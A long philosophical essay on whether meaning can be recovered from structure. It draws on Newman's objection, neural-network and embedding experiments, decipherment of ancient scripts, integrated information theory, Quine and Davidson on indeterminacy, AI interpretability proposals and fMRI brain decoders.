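In "The Location of Meaning", a chapter of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter imagines an alien civilisation finding a gramophone record drifting through space. He distinguishes three layers of message. The frame message is that the object carries a message, which the finders might guess from its intricate groove. The outer message is how to decode it, which here means building something like a record player. The inner message is what the sender wanted to convey, in this case the music. The sender can't explain the decoding by enclosing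 instructions, because the finders would have to decode those too.

Hofstadter thinks the finders would understand some messages better than others. A piece by Bach has so many patterns connecting its parts that they might appreciate much of it. John Cage's *Imaginary Landscape No. 4*, in which performers turn the dials of twelve radios, would probably make no sense to anyone who didn't know the history of Western music.

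A sceptic could compare the record to the buttons on a jukebox, which trigger a song stored in the machine, not in the buttons. Hofstadter answers that if intelligent beings everywhere would get the same meaning from a message, we may as well say that the meaning is in the message. He compares meaning to weight, which seems to belong to the object alone as long as nobody leaves the Earth. His answer depends on whether different minds would respond alike. Researchers can't test that on aliens, but they can test how much the structure of a neural network or a lost script reveals about its content.

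### Counting what structure leaves open

Suppose someone finds the rules of rock-paper-scissors with the names replaced by letters: x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x. There are six ways to assign the three names to the three letters, and three of them fit the rules.

| x | y | z |
|---|---|---|
| rock | scissors | paper |
| scissors | paper | rock |
| paper | rock | scissors |

In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, Lässig (2025) proposes measuring the ambiguity of a representation as H(I|R), the average number of bits still needed to identify the interpretation I once the representation R is known. When all the remaining interpretations are equally likely, this is the base-2 logarithm of how many there are. Suppose the letters x, y and z stand for rock, paper and scissors in an unknown order. The ambiguity is log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits without the rules for which letter beats which,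 and log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits with them. The rules supply exactly one bit, the direction of the cycle. They can't resolve the rest, because each letter beats one of the others and loses to the other. One outside fact, such as that x is rock, would then settle all three names.

A ranking doesn't have this symmetry. If x is above y, y is above z, and the letters stand for gold, silver and bronze medals, only one assignment fits, so the ambiguity is log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

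The ambiguity is zero only for someone who already knows that the letters stand for medals. The same chain also fits sergeant, corporal and private, or large, medium and small. If 1,000 such trios were equally likely, the ambiguity would be log₂ 1,000, or almost 10 bits. Nothing in the chain limits the number of candidates to 1,000.

### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know only the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions. The mathematician Max Newman objected a year later that we would then know hardly anything about it. His argument, applied to the ranked chain, goes like this:

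1. In logic, any set of ordered pairs is a relation.
2. Take any three things, such as a teapot, a shoe and the Moon. The pairs (teapot, shoe), (shoe, Moon) and (teapot, Moon) form a relation with the same structure as the ranking of medals.
3. Anyone can do the same for any structure and any collection with the right number of members.
4. Therefore someone who knows only that some relation among certain things has a given structure knows only how many things there are.

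Russell wrote to Newman and conceded the point.

A richer web of relations is not enough by itself to recover meaning. However intricate the relations among 10,000 words are, somebody could impose the same pattern on 10,000 pebbles by listing the right pairs. A defender of structure can reply that listing two pebbles as a pair doesn't relate them in any sense that matters. If only relations like "is heavier than" or "causes" count, a sufficiently rich web might fit very few domains, or only one. This restriction is reasonable, but the outsider now has to know what kind of relation the web records, which the bare structure doesn't specify.

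Philosophers face the same difficulty when they explain what a brain state represents by its resemblance to something outside. Johnson (2002), in *Structural Semantics*, proposes that a mental state represents an external system when there is a homomorphism between them, a mapping that carries the relations in one over to the other. She accepts that more than one external system will always meet this condition, and much of her dissertation responds to this "uniqueness problem". Williams (2017), in *Predictive Processing and the Representation Wars*, also bases content on resemblance, but makes it relative to the organism.

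Collins (2009) proposes in *The Nature and Implementation of Representation in Biological Systems* that the causal history of a state determines which thing it is about, while something like shared structure determines what it conveys about that thing. For example, a street plan of a town built on a grid might fit several towns, but it is a plan of the one the surveyor walked around. Its lines still carry information about that town's streets. This seems a sensible compromise, but it gives up the idea that structure alone is enough to recover meaning, because nobody could tell from the plan which town the surveyor walked around.

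### Scrambled neurons

Lässig tested how much meaning can be recovered from structure in a real but very small case. He trained networks to recognise images of handwritten digits. Each network had ten output neurons, one per digit, and he shuffled them so that their positions did not reveal which digit each one represented. He compared the incoming weights of every pair of output neurons by cosine similarity. The resulting ten-by-ten table plays the same role as the "beats" relation in the toy case.

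To identify the neurons, he averaged the tables of five other networks whose neurons he had not shuffled. He then tried all 3,628,800 orderings of the test network's neurons and kept the one whose table was closest to the average. He also tried a decoder trained on the tables of 800 labelled networks. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| How the networks were trained | Correct by matching | Correct by trained decoder |
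|---|---|---|
| With dropout | 100% | About 75% |
| Without dropout | 38% | About 25% |
| Not at all | 12% | 10% |

Dropout means randomly switching off some units during training, in this case 20% of the hidden ones. Networks trained with and without it recognised digits almost equally well, so a network's accuracy is a poor guide to how easily someone could identify its neurons.

The controls support the idea that the whole set of similarities between neurons matters. Untrained networks gave results close to chance, as expected. With only two output neurons, matching did no better than chance, because the similarity between two neurons is the same in either order. Accuracy rose further above chance as Lässig included more neurons. The trained decoder did much worse when it had only the target neuron's similarities to the others and not the others' similarities to each other.

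Ten equally likely digits leave log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits of ambiguity. Lässig calculates that 38% accuracy leaves at most 88% of this, or about 2.9 bits, and that 100% accuracy leaves none. But the 100% figure comes from only ten test networks, and a method that failed on one network in four would still succeed on all ten about 6% of the time.

Both methods also needed networks with known labels. Lässig considers the objection that this makes the methods external decoders, like the software that turns a string of bits into a picture. He replies that they discover structure instead of imposing it, since the same pattern recurs in networks with different starting weights and architectures. He is right that the match is not a convention. It shows that a neuron has the same role in its own network as the neurons labelled "7" have in theirs, but the name "7" came from the labels. Someone who knew what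 digits look like might guess some names without labels, perhaps by looking for a pair of neurons as similar as 4 and 9, but that knowledge is also outside help.

Lässig acknowledges that he measured H(I|R,C) rather than H(I|R), where C is the context, including the fact that the networks are digit classifiers. He suggests that a decoder trained on many kinds of network might also infer the context from structure. As evidence, he reports that a decoder distinguished dropout networks trained on digits from those trained on pictures of clothing with 99.8% accuracy. That decoder chose between two options and had seen labelled examples of both, whereas Newman's objection concerns an unlimited number of options.

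Even a perfect match would identify only the shapes of the numerals. If a community wrote "3" for the number eight and "8" for the number three, a network that sorted its numerals could have the same connections as one that sorts ours. This is the same problem as with "burro".

Lässig also tried to recover where each input neuron's pixel was in the image. His decoder explained 84% of the variation in the pixels' distance from the centre for networks trained without dropout, and 70% for networks trained with it. This distance alone does not determine a pixel's position, because a pixel near the top and another near the bottom can be equally far from the centre.

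### Translating without a dictionary

Two embedding models usually turn the same sentence into unrelated lists of numbers. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared two models, GTE and GTR, and found an average cosine similarity of only 0.04 between their embeddings of the same text. Researchers normally learn to translate between models from pairs of embeddings known to come from the same text, but the paper's method, vec2vec, learns to translate without any pairs.

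It learns a translation in each direction by way of a shared space, and adjusts the translations to satisfy several requirements at once:

- A second network, trained to tell translated embeddings from genuine ones, should be unable to do so.
- An embedding that goes to the other model's space and back should end up where it started.
- So should an embedding that goes into the shared space and straight back to its own.
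- Embeddings should stand in much the same relations to each other after translation as before.

Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on a million passages for each model, with no passage in both sets. They then translated GTE embeddings of new passages and compared each one with 8,192 GTR embeddings. For 91% of the passages, the closest GTR embedding was that of the same passage. When they removed either the second or the last requirement from training, accuracy fell to about zero.

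The toy case suggests why structure alone can be enough to recover meaning. A lopsided cloud of points, like a ranking, can be lined up with a copy of itself in only one way, while a perfectly round cloud, like rock-paper-scissors, can be rotated and still match. Li and colleagues assumed a round cloud when they proved that unlabelled texts cannot identify an axis for "novelty". The clouds that real embedding models produce seem to be lopsided enough for vec2vec to work.

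The method has limits. On medical records, which differed greatly from the training passages, translation from GTE to GTR was 12% accurate, and for some other pairs of models accuracy was 1%. Translations to and from CLIP, a model trained partly on images, ranged from 0% to 72% accurate. With 10,000 GTE embeddings to learn from, accuracy on ordinary passages was 1%, compared with 81% for 50,000. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations for the alignment.

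They also turned translated embeddings of 50 company emails back into rough text. For some pairs of models, the language model GPT-4o classified as many as 80% of these texts as revealing something about the original email, including names, dates and lunch orders. Someone who stole only the vectors could therefore learn something about the documents behind them. This counts against reading the no-extraction claim to mean that vectors are useless to outsiders.

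But the thief would have more than the vectors. Jha and colleagues assumed that the hidden documents were English text, and they could run a second model on any sentence they liked. They could find out what a region of that model's space stands for by running the model on sentences they already understood. If nobody could run or interpret either model, vec2vec might still translate between their vectors just as well, but nobody would know what the vectors were about.

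Jha and colleagues see their results as evidence that networks with the same training objective and the same kind of data converge on a universal structure. Hofstadter's answer to the jukebox requires roughly this kind of convergence, but the evidence covers only a narrow range of minds, because all of these models learned from material that people produced.

### Lost languages

Programs that decipher ancient scripts use similar help. Benjamin Snyder, Regina Barzilay and Kevin Knight (2010) wrote one that compared texts in Ugaritic, a language of Bronze Age Syria, with Hebrew. It matched 29 of the 30 Ugaritic letters to the right Hebrew ones, and found the right Hebrew relative for 60% of the Ugaritic words that have one. In 2019, Jiaming Luo, Yuan Cao and Barzilay used a program to match Linear B, a script from Bronze Age Greece, with later Greek, and it got about 67% of the related words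 right. Scholars had deciphered both scripts decades earlier, so the researchers could check the answers. Both programs relied on a known language from the same family and on the assumption that related words have similar spellings.

The human decipherment of Linear B shows more clearly what structure alone cannot determine. Alice Kober noticed groups of words that differed only in their endings. She and Michael Ventris used such patterns to work out which signs probably shared a consonant and which shared a vowel, without knowing what any of the consonants or vowels were. Ventris arranged the signs in a grid. In 1952 he guessed that certain words were the names of Cretan towns such as Knossos, which gave him sounds for a few signs, and he then used the grid to work out the sounds of many others. The language turned out to be Greek. The place names had the same role in the decipherment as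 "x is rock" has in the toy case.

Linear A, an older Cretan script, shares many signs with Linear B, so scholars can read much of it aloud, at least approximately. They can't understand most of it because they know of no related language. One exception is the word *ku-ro*, which scholars take to mean "total" because it appears at the end of lists, next to a number that is often the sum of the numbers above it.

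Scholars worked out that *ku-ro* means "total" from the arrangement of marks on the Cretan tablets, without using a related language. This makes it better evidence than Ugaritic that meaning can be recovered from structure. But the scholars also knew how to keep accounts, as the Cretans did. A reader without that knowledge would see only that certain groups of strokes tended to follow others.

### Meaning as causal structure

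All these examples concern what an outsider can work out. A conscious mind presumably doesn't have to decipher itself, so perhaps its states mean something to it even if nobody else can tell what. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed as a theory of consciousness, includes a claim of this kind. *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching* (Mayner, Juel and Tononi, 2024) argues that the structure of causes and effects within a system fully accounts for how an experience feels, and that "the meaning is the feeling". On this view, a stimulus triggers the meaning but doesn't supply it, so a dream of a forest could mean the same as the sight of one.

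In outline, a researcher would compute the meaning like this:

1. For every state in which someone could put the system, list the probabilities of the states that could follow.
2. Find the most integrated set of units. To score a set, divide it into parts in the way that makes the least difference, and calculate how much of its causal power the division destroys.
3. For each group of units in that set, find the cause and the effect within the set that the group's present state most strongly specifies. If no division of the group leaves these intact, they form a "distinction". Its value, φ, measures how much the least damaging division would destroy.
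4. Find the relations among the distinctions, which occur where their causes or effects overlap.
5. The distinctions and relations together are the meaning. The sum of their φ values, Φ, is its quantity.

So the theory denies both that meaning has no quantity and that it cannot be extracted, at least for the meaning of experiences. Like Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measures, the quantity alone would not distinguish one meaning from another, but the structure would.

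Mayner and colleagues tried this on a simulated network of 13 units that detects patterns of active inputs. With every unit off and the inputs disconnected, they found 115 distinctions and 54,432 relations, with a Φ of 404.44. These figures cover only a sample of the structure, because a full calculation was infeasible even for 13 units. They also assumed, without checking, that the network was a maximally integrated set. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so nobody is close to using this method to measure what a person means.

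Their most interesting result comes from comparing two such networks. One has detectors for short unbroken segments (01110, 01100 or 00110), and the other has detectors for an odd number of active inputs in the centre (01110 or 00100). When the input contains 01110, every unit in the first network is in the same state as its counterpart in the second. The causal structures still differ, because the detectors would have responded differently to other inputs. According to the theory, the pattern therefore means "segment" to one network and "centred odd" to the other. If this is right, a researcher could not determine meaning from a recording of activity alone, however detailed, and would also need to know what the units would have done in other circumstances.

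The theory also provides a number for how far a stimulus caused the state of a group of units:

t = log₂(p/q) / log₂(1/q)

Here p is the probability of that state given the stimulus, and q is its average probability over all possible stimuli. If a stimulus raises the probability from 1/4 to 1/2, then t is 1/2, and if it makes the state certain, t is 1. Weighting the φ values by t gives the amount of meaning the stimulus triggered. Mayner and colleagues expect a frame of a film to trigger much more meaning than television static.

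Newman's objection has less force here than against Russell, because the relations are causal and not arbitrary lists of pairs. But the theory gets its determinate meanings partly by leaving reference out. The networks' segment pattern has the same meaning whether it was produced by a real segment in the environment, two shorter segments that happened to overlap, or pure noise. Two people in the same brain state would have experiences with the same meaning, even if one of them lived on Twin Earth. Meaning in this sense is closer to narrow content than to what a word is about. It is also unclear how a researcher could get from 54,432 relations to a word like "segment" without already knowing which inputs the detectors respond to, as Mayner and colleagues did because they had designed the detectors.

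The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a more basic objection in 2014. He argued that an earlier version of the theory implied that a large enough grid of simple logic gates would be more conscious than a person, even if it did nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted this consequence. If the meaning is the feeling, the grid would also contain more meaning than a human mind, and most people would count that as a reason to reject the measure.

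Adrien Doerig and colleagues (2019) pointed out that for any network with feedback loops, there is another without loops that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. According to the theory, the network without loops has a Φ of zero and experiences nothing. Yet both networks would give identical answers if asked what they saw, so no experiment that relies on such answers could confirm that only one of them had an experience. Defenders reply that they derive the theory from features shared by all experiences, and that the two networks differ physically in ways a researcher could examine. Examining the networks would confirm that their causal structures differ, but it would not establish that one of those structures is a meaning.

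## Ascribing meaning as a kind of measurement

People assign numbers to temperatures by a rule. The number 20 is not a part of the air in a room at 20 °C, but assigning it to the room's temperature can still be right or wrong. Some philosophers think interpreters assign meanings to words and thoughts in much the same way. They agree with the no-extraction claim that a meaning is not a part of a sentence or a brain state, but they think an interpreter can check whether an assignment fits. Their view developed in response to an argument that more than one assignment always fits.

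### A rabbit and its parts

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagines a linguist among people whose language no outsider has translated. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist guesses that the word means "rabbit" and tests this by asking "gavagai?" in various situations and noting whether people agree. But whenever a rabbit is present, so are undetached parts of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. People would give the same answers if "gavagai" applied to either of these instead.

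A linguist translating the unknown word "gavagai" could point to a rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. If people say yes, the word seems to apply to the whole animal. But the encyclopedia entry *Quine Willard van Orman 1908* explains that she can't ask this until she has translated their word for "same". If the phrase she used really means "belongs to the same animal as", people would say yes even if "gavagai" meant "rabbit part". Quine thinks many complete sets of such guesses about meaning would fit everything the speakers are disposed to say but lead to incompatible translations.

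The example is more realistic than it sounds. Foley (2007), writing as a field linguist in *Reason, understanding and the limits of translation*, suggests that "gavagai" could mean something like "rabbit stuff". He mentions Yucatec, a Mayan language, as a real language whose nouns may work differently from English ones. He adds that translators tend to make the guesses their own language suggests.

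### Reinterpreting every name

Quine later found a way to produce rival interpretations for any language. He used what he called a proxy function, which replaces each thing with another and never replaces two things with the same one. *Ontological relativity II* (2019), a lecture handout, illustrates this with a function that maps each object to the rest of the world, so that "Harry" refers to everything except Harry.

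The same trick works in a room with three people. Suppose Harry and Ann are tall and Ben is not. We can reinterpret each name to refer to the other two people, as a pair.

| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Reinterpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Harry" | Harry | The pair Ann and Ben |
| "Ann" | Ann | The pair Harry and Ben |
| "Ben" | Ben | The pair Harry and Ann |
| "is tall" | Applies to Harry and to Ann | Applies to the pair Ann and Ben and to the pair Harry and Ben |

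"Harry is tall" is still true, because "Harry" now refers to Ann and Ben, and "is tall" applies to that pair. "Ben is tall" is still false, because "is tall" does not apply to Harry and Ann. In general, if f is the proxy function, a is any object and F is the set of things a predicate applies to, then

a is in F if and only if f(a) is in f(F)

where f(F) is the set of replacements for the members of F. Words for relations, such as "taught", work the same way. Since every simple sentence keeps its truth value, so does every sentence that combines simple ones with "not", "and" or "or". "Everyone is tall" keeps its truth value too, provided that "everyone" now covers the pairs. Someone who knew only which sentences were true could not tell which interpretation was the ordinary one. Max Newman had used a similar trick to show how little bare structure tells us about the world.

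An obvious reply is that "Harry" refers to Harry because Harry, and not the pair of other people, causes us to use the name. Hilary Putnam, who gave a similar argument, answered that we can reinterpret the word "causes" as well. David Lewis objected that, for a causal theorist, Harry has to cause our use of the name, whatever anyone means by "causes". It isn't enough for a sentence about causes to come out true on some interpretation. Lewis seems right, but his reply doesn't help much with "gavagai", since a rabbit's ear can also cause someone to say the word.

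An opponent could go further and say that it is a basic fact about the speakers that they mean "rabbit". Nimtz (2005) points out in *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy* that Quine's argument assumes instead that facts about meaning depend on facts of other kinds. He calls this assumption sensible, and anyone who hopes to measure meaning with an instrument has to share it.

### Celsius and Fahrenheit

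The American philosopher Donald Davidson accepted that more than one interpretation always fits, and thought this was nothing to worry about. We can describe the freezing point of water as 0 °C or as 32 °F, and convert between the scales with

F = 1.8 × C + 32

*A Defense of Derangement* (Pietroski 1994) quotes another of Davidson's examples. If the numbers 1, 2 and 3 capture how much someone values three options, then so do −17, −2 and 13, which come from multiplying each number by 15 and subtracting 32. Suppose the options are a day at home, a day at the beach and a day in the mountains, and the person doesn't care whether she gets the beach for certain or a coin toss between the other two. On the first set of numbers, the coin toss is worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2, the same as the beach. On the second, it is worth (−17 + 13)/2 = −2, again the same as the beach, so both sets predict the same choices.

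Pietroski argues that two correct interpretations of a speaker don't show that there is no fact about what the speaker means, just as two temperature scales don't show that water has no definite freezing point. Both interpretations may describe the same ability in different terms. Davidson compares them to describing a stick as one yard long and as 36 inches long, which are the same length.

In this comparison, the proxy function is the conversion formula. Mixing the schemes leads to errors. Someone who reads 30 °F as 30 °C will think it is hot when it is just below freezing. Likewise, "Harry is tall" would become false if an interpreter took the names from the middle column of the table and "is tall" from the last one, instead of staying in one column.

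### Two unknowns

Before comparing schemes, an interpreter needs to find one that works. *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (2019) gives two requirements that Davidson places on such a scheme. It has to show how the meaning of a sentence depends on its parts, and the interpreter must be able to test it with evidence she can get. For every sentence, the scheme should produce a statement such as

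"Es regnet" is true in German if and only if it is raining.

The evidence might be that a man called Kurt accepts "Es regnet" when it is raining near him and rejects it when it isn't. But whether Kurt accepts the sentence depends on both what he takes it to mean and what he believes about the weather. The interpreter knows neither, so she can't work out either one from his responses alone.

Davidson's solution is the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that Kurt is right about most things, by her own standards, and uses that assumption to work out what his words mean. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides the principle into correspondence and coherence. Roughly, correspondence means that the speaker's beliefs fit his surroundings, and coherence means that they fit each other.

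Charity doesn't require the interpreter to treat every belief as true. In one of Davidson's examples, a ketch sails past and your friend admires the "yawl". Both are sailing boats, but a ketch has its smaller rear mast in front of the rudder, and a yawl has it behind. Your friend may have misjudged where the mast is, or he may have seen it correctly and use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. Asking him where the mast is would usually settle it, but you can defend either reading for a long time if you are willing to reinterpret enough of his other words.

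This case fits the temperature comparison less well than the proxy functions do. Your friend made a mistake on one reading but not on the other, whereas switching between Celsius and Fahrenheit never changes whether a thermometer is broken. *On the nature of meaning and its indeterminacy* (1995) similarly distinguishes indeterminacy about what words refer to from indeterminacy about which sentences are true, and considers whether both have an equivalent in measurement. *Measuring the Mental* defends the comparison but traces much of the indeterminacy of meaning to rationality. An interpreter who relies on charity can't choose between two readings that make a speaker equally reasonable.

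### Beliefs without sentences in the head

In *The Measure of Mind* (2007), the philosopher Robert Matthews applies the comparison to beliefs in general. "Ann believes that it is raining" seems to relate Ann to a proposition, just as "the room is at 20 °C" seems to relate the room to a number. Matthews thinks that in both cases we locate a state in a space of possible states. We use numbers for temperatures because relations among numbers mirror relations among temperatures. We use sentences for beliefs for the same reason, since relations such as one sentence following from another mirror relations among beliefs.

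So we can't assume that a state shares every property of whatever we use to describe it. A room's temperature can be 20 degrees, and the number 20 is even, but the temperature isn't. Similarly, "it is raining in Oslo" contains a word for Oslo, but it doesn't follow that Ann's brain state has a separate part for Oslo. Jerry Fodor thought that brains do contain sentence-like representations, and he may be right, but the way we report beliefs isn't enough to show it.

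Daniel Dennett gives the example of a chess program designer who complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The complaint was accurate and useful for predicting the program's moves, even though the program's code contained no such instruction or statement.

Matthews's account also suggests an answer to Gualtiero Piccinini's puzzle about how the content of his dog's brain state could make her lick his face. The heat of a stove melts butter, and the number 200 only identifies how hot the stove is. Similarly, the brain state causes the licking, and "he is back home" only identifies that state. This answer gives content no causal role of its own, so it won't satisfy anyone who thinks content must have one.

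### What the scales preserve

The comparison works for temperature because scientists can say what every good scale has to preserve. They can tell which of two bodies is hotter by putting them in contact and seeing which way heat flows. Equal differences in temperature also stay equal from one scale to another, as with any interval scale. Davidson's preference example has a similar test, since the coin toss reveals whether two differences in value are equal. Philosophers disagree, however, about what has to stay the same between two interpretations of a speaker.

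If the answer is logical relations among beliefs, these hold less reliably than relations of temperature among stoves. If one stove is hotter than a second and the second is hotter than a third, the first is hotter than the third. But a man can believe that the shop closes at six on Sundays and that today is Sunday, and still set out for the shop at seven. Joel Michell's complaint about psychologists seems to apply here, because an interpreter who relies on charity assumes that beliefs have this structure instead of testing whether they do. Davidson would answer that this assumption could not turn out false, since a creature with no coherent pattern in what it said would not have beliefs at all. He may be right, but then an interpreter can't count a speaker's coherence as evidence for the method.

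*Concept Alignment* (2024) responds to Quine by arguing that mutual understanding should rest on a shared conceptual structure. That would narrow the range of possible interpretations, but we would first have to establish that a stranger, or a language model, shares our conceptual structure, which also requires interpretation.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues instead that only speakers' intentions and a community's conventions can settle which of the infinitely many possible interpretations of a set of marks is right. Foley describes a case that challenges the claim about intentions. In Yimas, a village in Papua New Guinea, people speak both the local language, also called Yimas, and Tok Pisin. The headman usually speaks Tok Pisin, which suits his political position, but he speaks Yimas with his mother. If he spoke Tok Pisin to her, people would think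 he meant that he was displeased with her, even if he had only spoken it out of habit. Foley says the headman would agree with them on reflection.

A further difficulty is that the interpreter measures meaning with her own language. We understand numbers without knowing anything about temperature, and it doesn't matter that 0°C and 32°F use different numbers for the same temperature. But an English speaker knows that "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" mean different things. Ernest Lepore and Kirk Ludwig object that Davidson has to treat sentences as equivalent even when the interpreter can tell them apart. Davidson could reply that she can also tell 0 from 32, and only has to say which scale she is using. That reply works only if her own words have settled meanings, and Quine's argument applies to English as much as to the language of the people who say "gavagai".

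### Lucie's credit score

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) apply externalism, in the tradition of Putnam and Burge, to neural networks. They imagine that a bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because a network called SmartCredit gave her a score of 550. The bank can show her every step of the calculation, including a neuron whose output begins with 13,483, but it can't tell her what that number means.

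Cappelen and Dever think Lucie is looking in the wrong place, like someone who studies the atoms of a banknote to find out why it is valuable. The programmers trained SmartCredit on millions of old cases that human assessors had scored. With other training data, the same starting network could have become a program that predicts people's favourite films. They argue that this kind of history makes "550" an assessment of Lucie's credit and not of her taste in films.

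Existing externalist theories don't quite fit networks, because philosophers developed them for human beings. For example, one explanation of why a person's visual experience represents a snake is that their ancestors had to avoid snakes. SmartCredit has no ancestors, so Cappelen and Dever want a more abstract theory that covers both humans and networks. There are many ways to make a theory more abstract, so Cappelen and Dever need a principle for choosing one.

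Charity is a candidate, but it can go badly wrong if it means making as many beliefs true as possible. The philosopher Timothy Williamson gives an example. Alex thinks he can read people's characters from their faces. He looks at Bea and wrongly decides that she has three traits. Ceres, a woman in New Zealand whom he has never met, happens to have all three. If "she" refers to Ceres, three of his four beliefs are true, whereas if it refers to Bea, only his belief that she is in front of him is true. Maximising true belief would therefore make "she" refer to Ceres, but Alex is obviously talking about Bea. Williamson's explanation is that we should maximise knowledge instead. Alex knows that Bea is in front of him because he can see her, but he would know nothing about Ceres, because his beliefs would be true of her only by luck.

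Cappelen and Dever would instead choose the theory of content that gives the interpreters the most knowledge, because people interpret AI systems to gain knowledge. On this principle, the network's mistakes might no longer count as mistakes. Suppose that SmartCredit's scores follow the wealth of an applicant's neighbourhood more closely than the risk of default. The bank would then be right more often if it read "550" as "lives in a poor area", but on that reading the network has not misjudged Lucie, and she wants to complain that it has. Cappelen and Dever can answer that their principle is for choosing a general theory, not for reading single outputs, and that on a theory based on training history, "550" is about credit even when the score is wrong. They would still have to show that such a theory gives us the most knowledge. They also start with the outputs that the system gives its users,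 and leave the neuron with the output of 13,483 for later work.

### Logging a system's thoughts

David Chalmers also wants to interpret the inside of a system. His *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes "thought logging", which means building a second system that keeps a running list of an AI system's beliefs, goals and similar states. He illustrates this with a very simple chess example.

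| State | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | I win this game |
| Judgement, with credence 0.8 | Moving the queen to f8 will win |
| Goal | I move the queen to f8 |
| Action | I move the queen to f8 |

Credence is degree of belief, so the system is 80% confident that the move will win. The log has to contain whole propositions because a list of active concepts could be dangerously ambiguous. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing that it should kill humans or that it shouldn't. The log also has to separate goals from beliefs, since believing that a war has started is very different from wanting to start one.

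Chalmers takes the basic idea from a 1974 paper by David Lewis, who imagined that we know all the physical facts about a man called Karl and want to work out what he believes, desires and means. Davidson's interpreter had only behaviour as evidence, but researchers studying a neural network can know nearly everything about its computation, including the weights, the activations and the training history. Like Matthews, Chalmers doesn't assume that the system contains a sentence for each line of the log.

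More facts rule out more interpretations, but perhaps not enough to leave only one. In *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference poster, Marcus Ashby argues that there may be no unique log to recover, in which case a logger's output would depend partly on choices its designers made beforehand. In the chess example, the system might move its queen because it wants to win and believes the move will win, or because it wants to lose and believes the move will lose. These interpretations differ by more than a choice of scale, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, because anyone responsible for the system would care a great deal which was true.

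By the principle of charity, the interpreter should prefer the first log if the move really does win, because that log gives the system a true belief and the second gives it a false one. But she can only apply this test if she knows which moves win. Chalmers acknowledges a similar problem with probes, which researchers train on examples where they already know the truth. Knowing the truth is easy for a board game and much harder for realistic cases. If a system knew more than its interpreters, it might be hardest to interpret where they most needed a log.

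He admits several other difficulties:

- A system that believes one thing arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it, so a complete log could be infinite. He suggests recording only active or important states.
- Nobody has a complete theory of which physical or computational conditions give a state its content, and there may not be one.
- If Putnam was right about Twin Earth, the log also depends on the system's surroundings. Chalmers would include facts about them where possible, and otherwise write "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water".
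- Present methods mostly find something like beliefs, and it isn't obvious how to extend them to goals.

Some systems may not have definite enough beliefs to log. Researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when they asked what tower Rome has, it didn't name the Eiffel Tower. An interpreter who cares about coherence should hesitate to say that the model believed the tower was in Rome. Chalmers thinks that when a model's answer depends on how someone asks, the model may have only something between believing and not believing.

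In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) ask what makes a network's internal state represent cats and not cat-shaped things, a question much like Quine's. They also doubt that there is one true way to divide a network into parts, and think the best division may depend on what researchers want to explain. A log for predicting chess moves might then differ from a log for detecting deception, and both could be correct.

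People can still test such logs. If a log lists winning as the goal and the system resigns a game that it judges to be won, something in the log is wrong, and a second researcher could find the mistake. Critics who call content ascription mere storytelling would not expect logs to be this testable. But the only quantity in Chalmers's example is the 0.8, which measures how confident the system is, not what it is confident about, and the rest of the log is in English. Writing or reading a thought log requires already understanding a language, whereas a thermostat can respond to a room's temperature without anyone assigning that temperature a number.

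## What brain decoders measure

A brain decoder can use a scan alone to predict which word, sentence or picture a person is looking at. It seems to extract a meaning from a vehicle, which the no-extraction claim says is impossible, but researchers must first supply the decoder with a good deal of information about meaning.

### From a scan to a word

Pereira, Lou and colleagues (2018), in *Toward a universal decoder of linguistic meaning from brain activation*, used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. A scan divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, each containing a huge number of neurons, and gives one value per voxel. So fMRI measures even the vehicle, the neural firing, only indirectly. The team built and tested their decoder in five steps, and every step relied on people who already understood the words.

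| Step | What the researchers did | Where human meanings came in |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing words | Grouped about 30,000 words into 200 clusters and chose 180 words to represent them | They dropped 20 clusters that they could not interpret and picked the words by hand |
| Scanning | Scanned 16 people who saw each word in a sentence, with a picture and among five related words | The context told people which sense of the word to think of |
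| Representing meanings | Gave each word an embedding of 300 numbers | The embeddings came from text that people wrote |
| Fitting | Found weights that turn voxel values into embeddings | The researchers knew which word went with each scan |
| Testing | Compared the predictions for new words with those words' embeddings | The researchers supplied the list of possible answers |

In the fitting step, the decoder predicts each of the 300 numbers by adding up the values of 5,000 voxels, each multiplied by its own weight:

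prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₀₀₀x₅₀₀₀

The x's are the voxel values in one scan, and the weights stay the same for every scan of that person. With 5,000 weights and only 170 training words, many sets of weights would fit the training data perfectly, and most of them would be useless for new words. Pereira and colleagues therefore used ridge regression, which looks for the weights that make this total as small as possible:

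sum of (true value − prediction)² + λ(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₅₀₀₀²)

The second part penalises large weights, and a larger λ makes the penalty stronger.

They then tested the decoder on the 10 words they had left out, and repeated the procedure until they had left out every word once. Suppose two of the words are "dog" and "bread". The decoder produces a list of numbers from each word's scan, and the answer counts as right if the lists are closer to the embeddings of their own words than to each other's. The decoder was right 77% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

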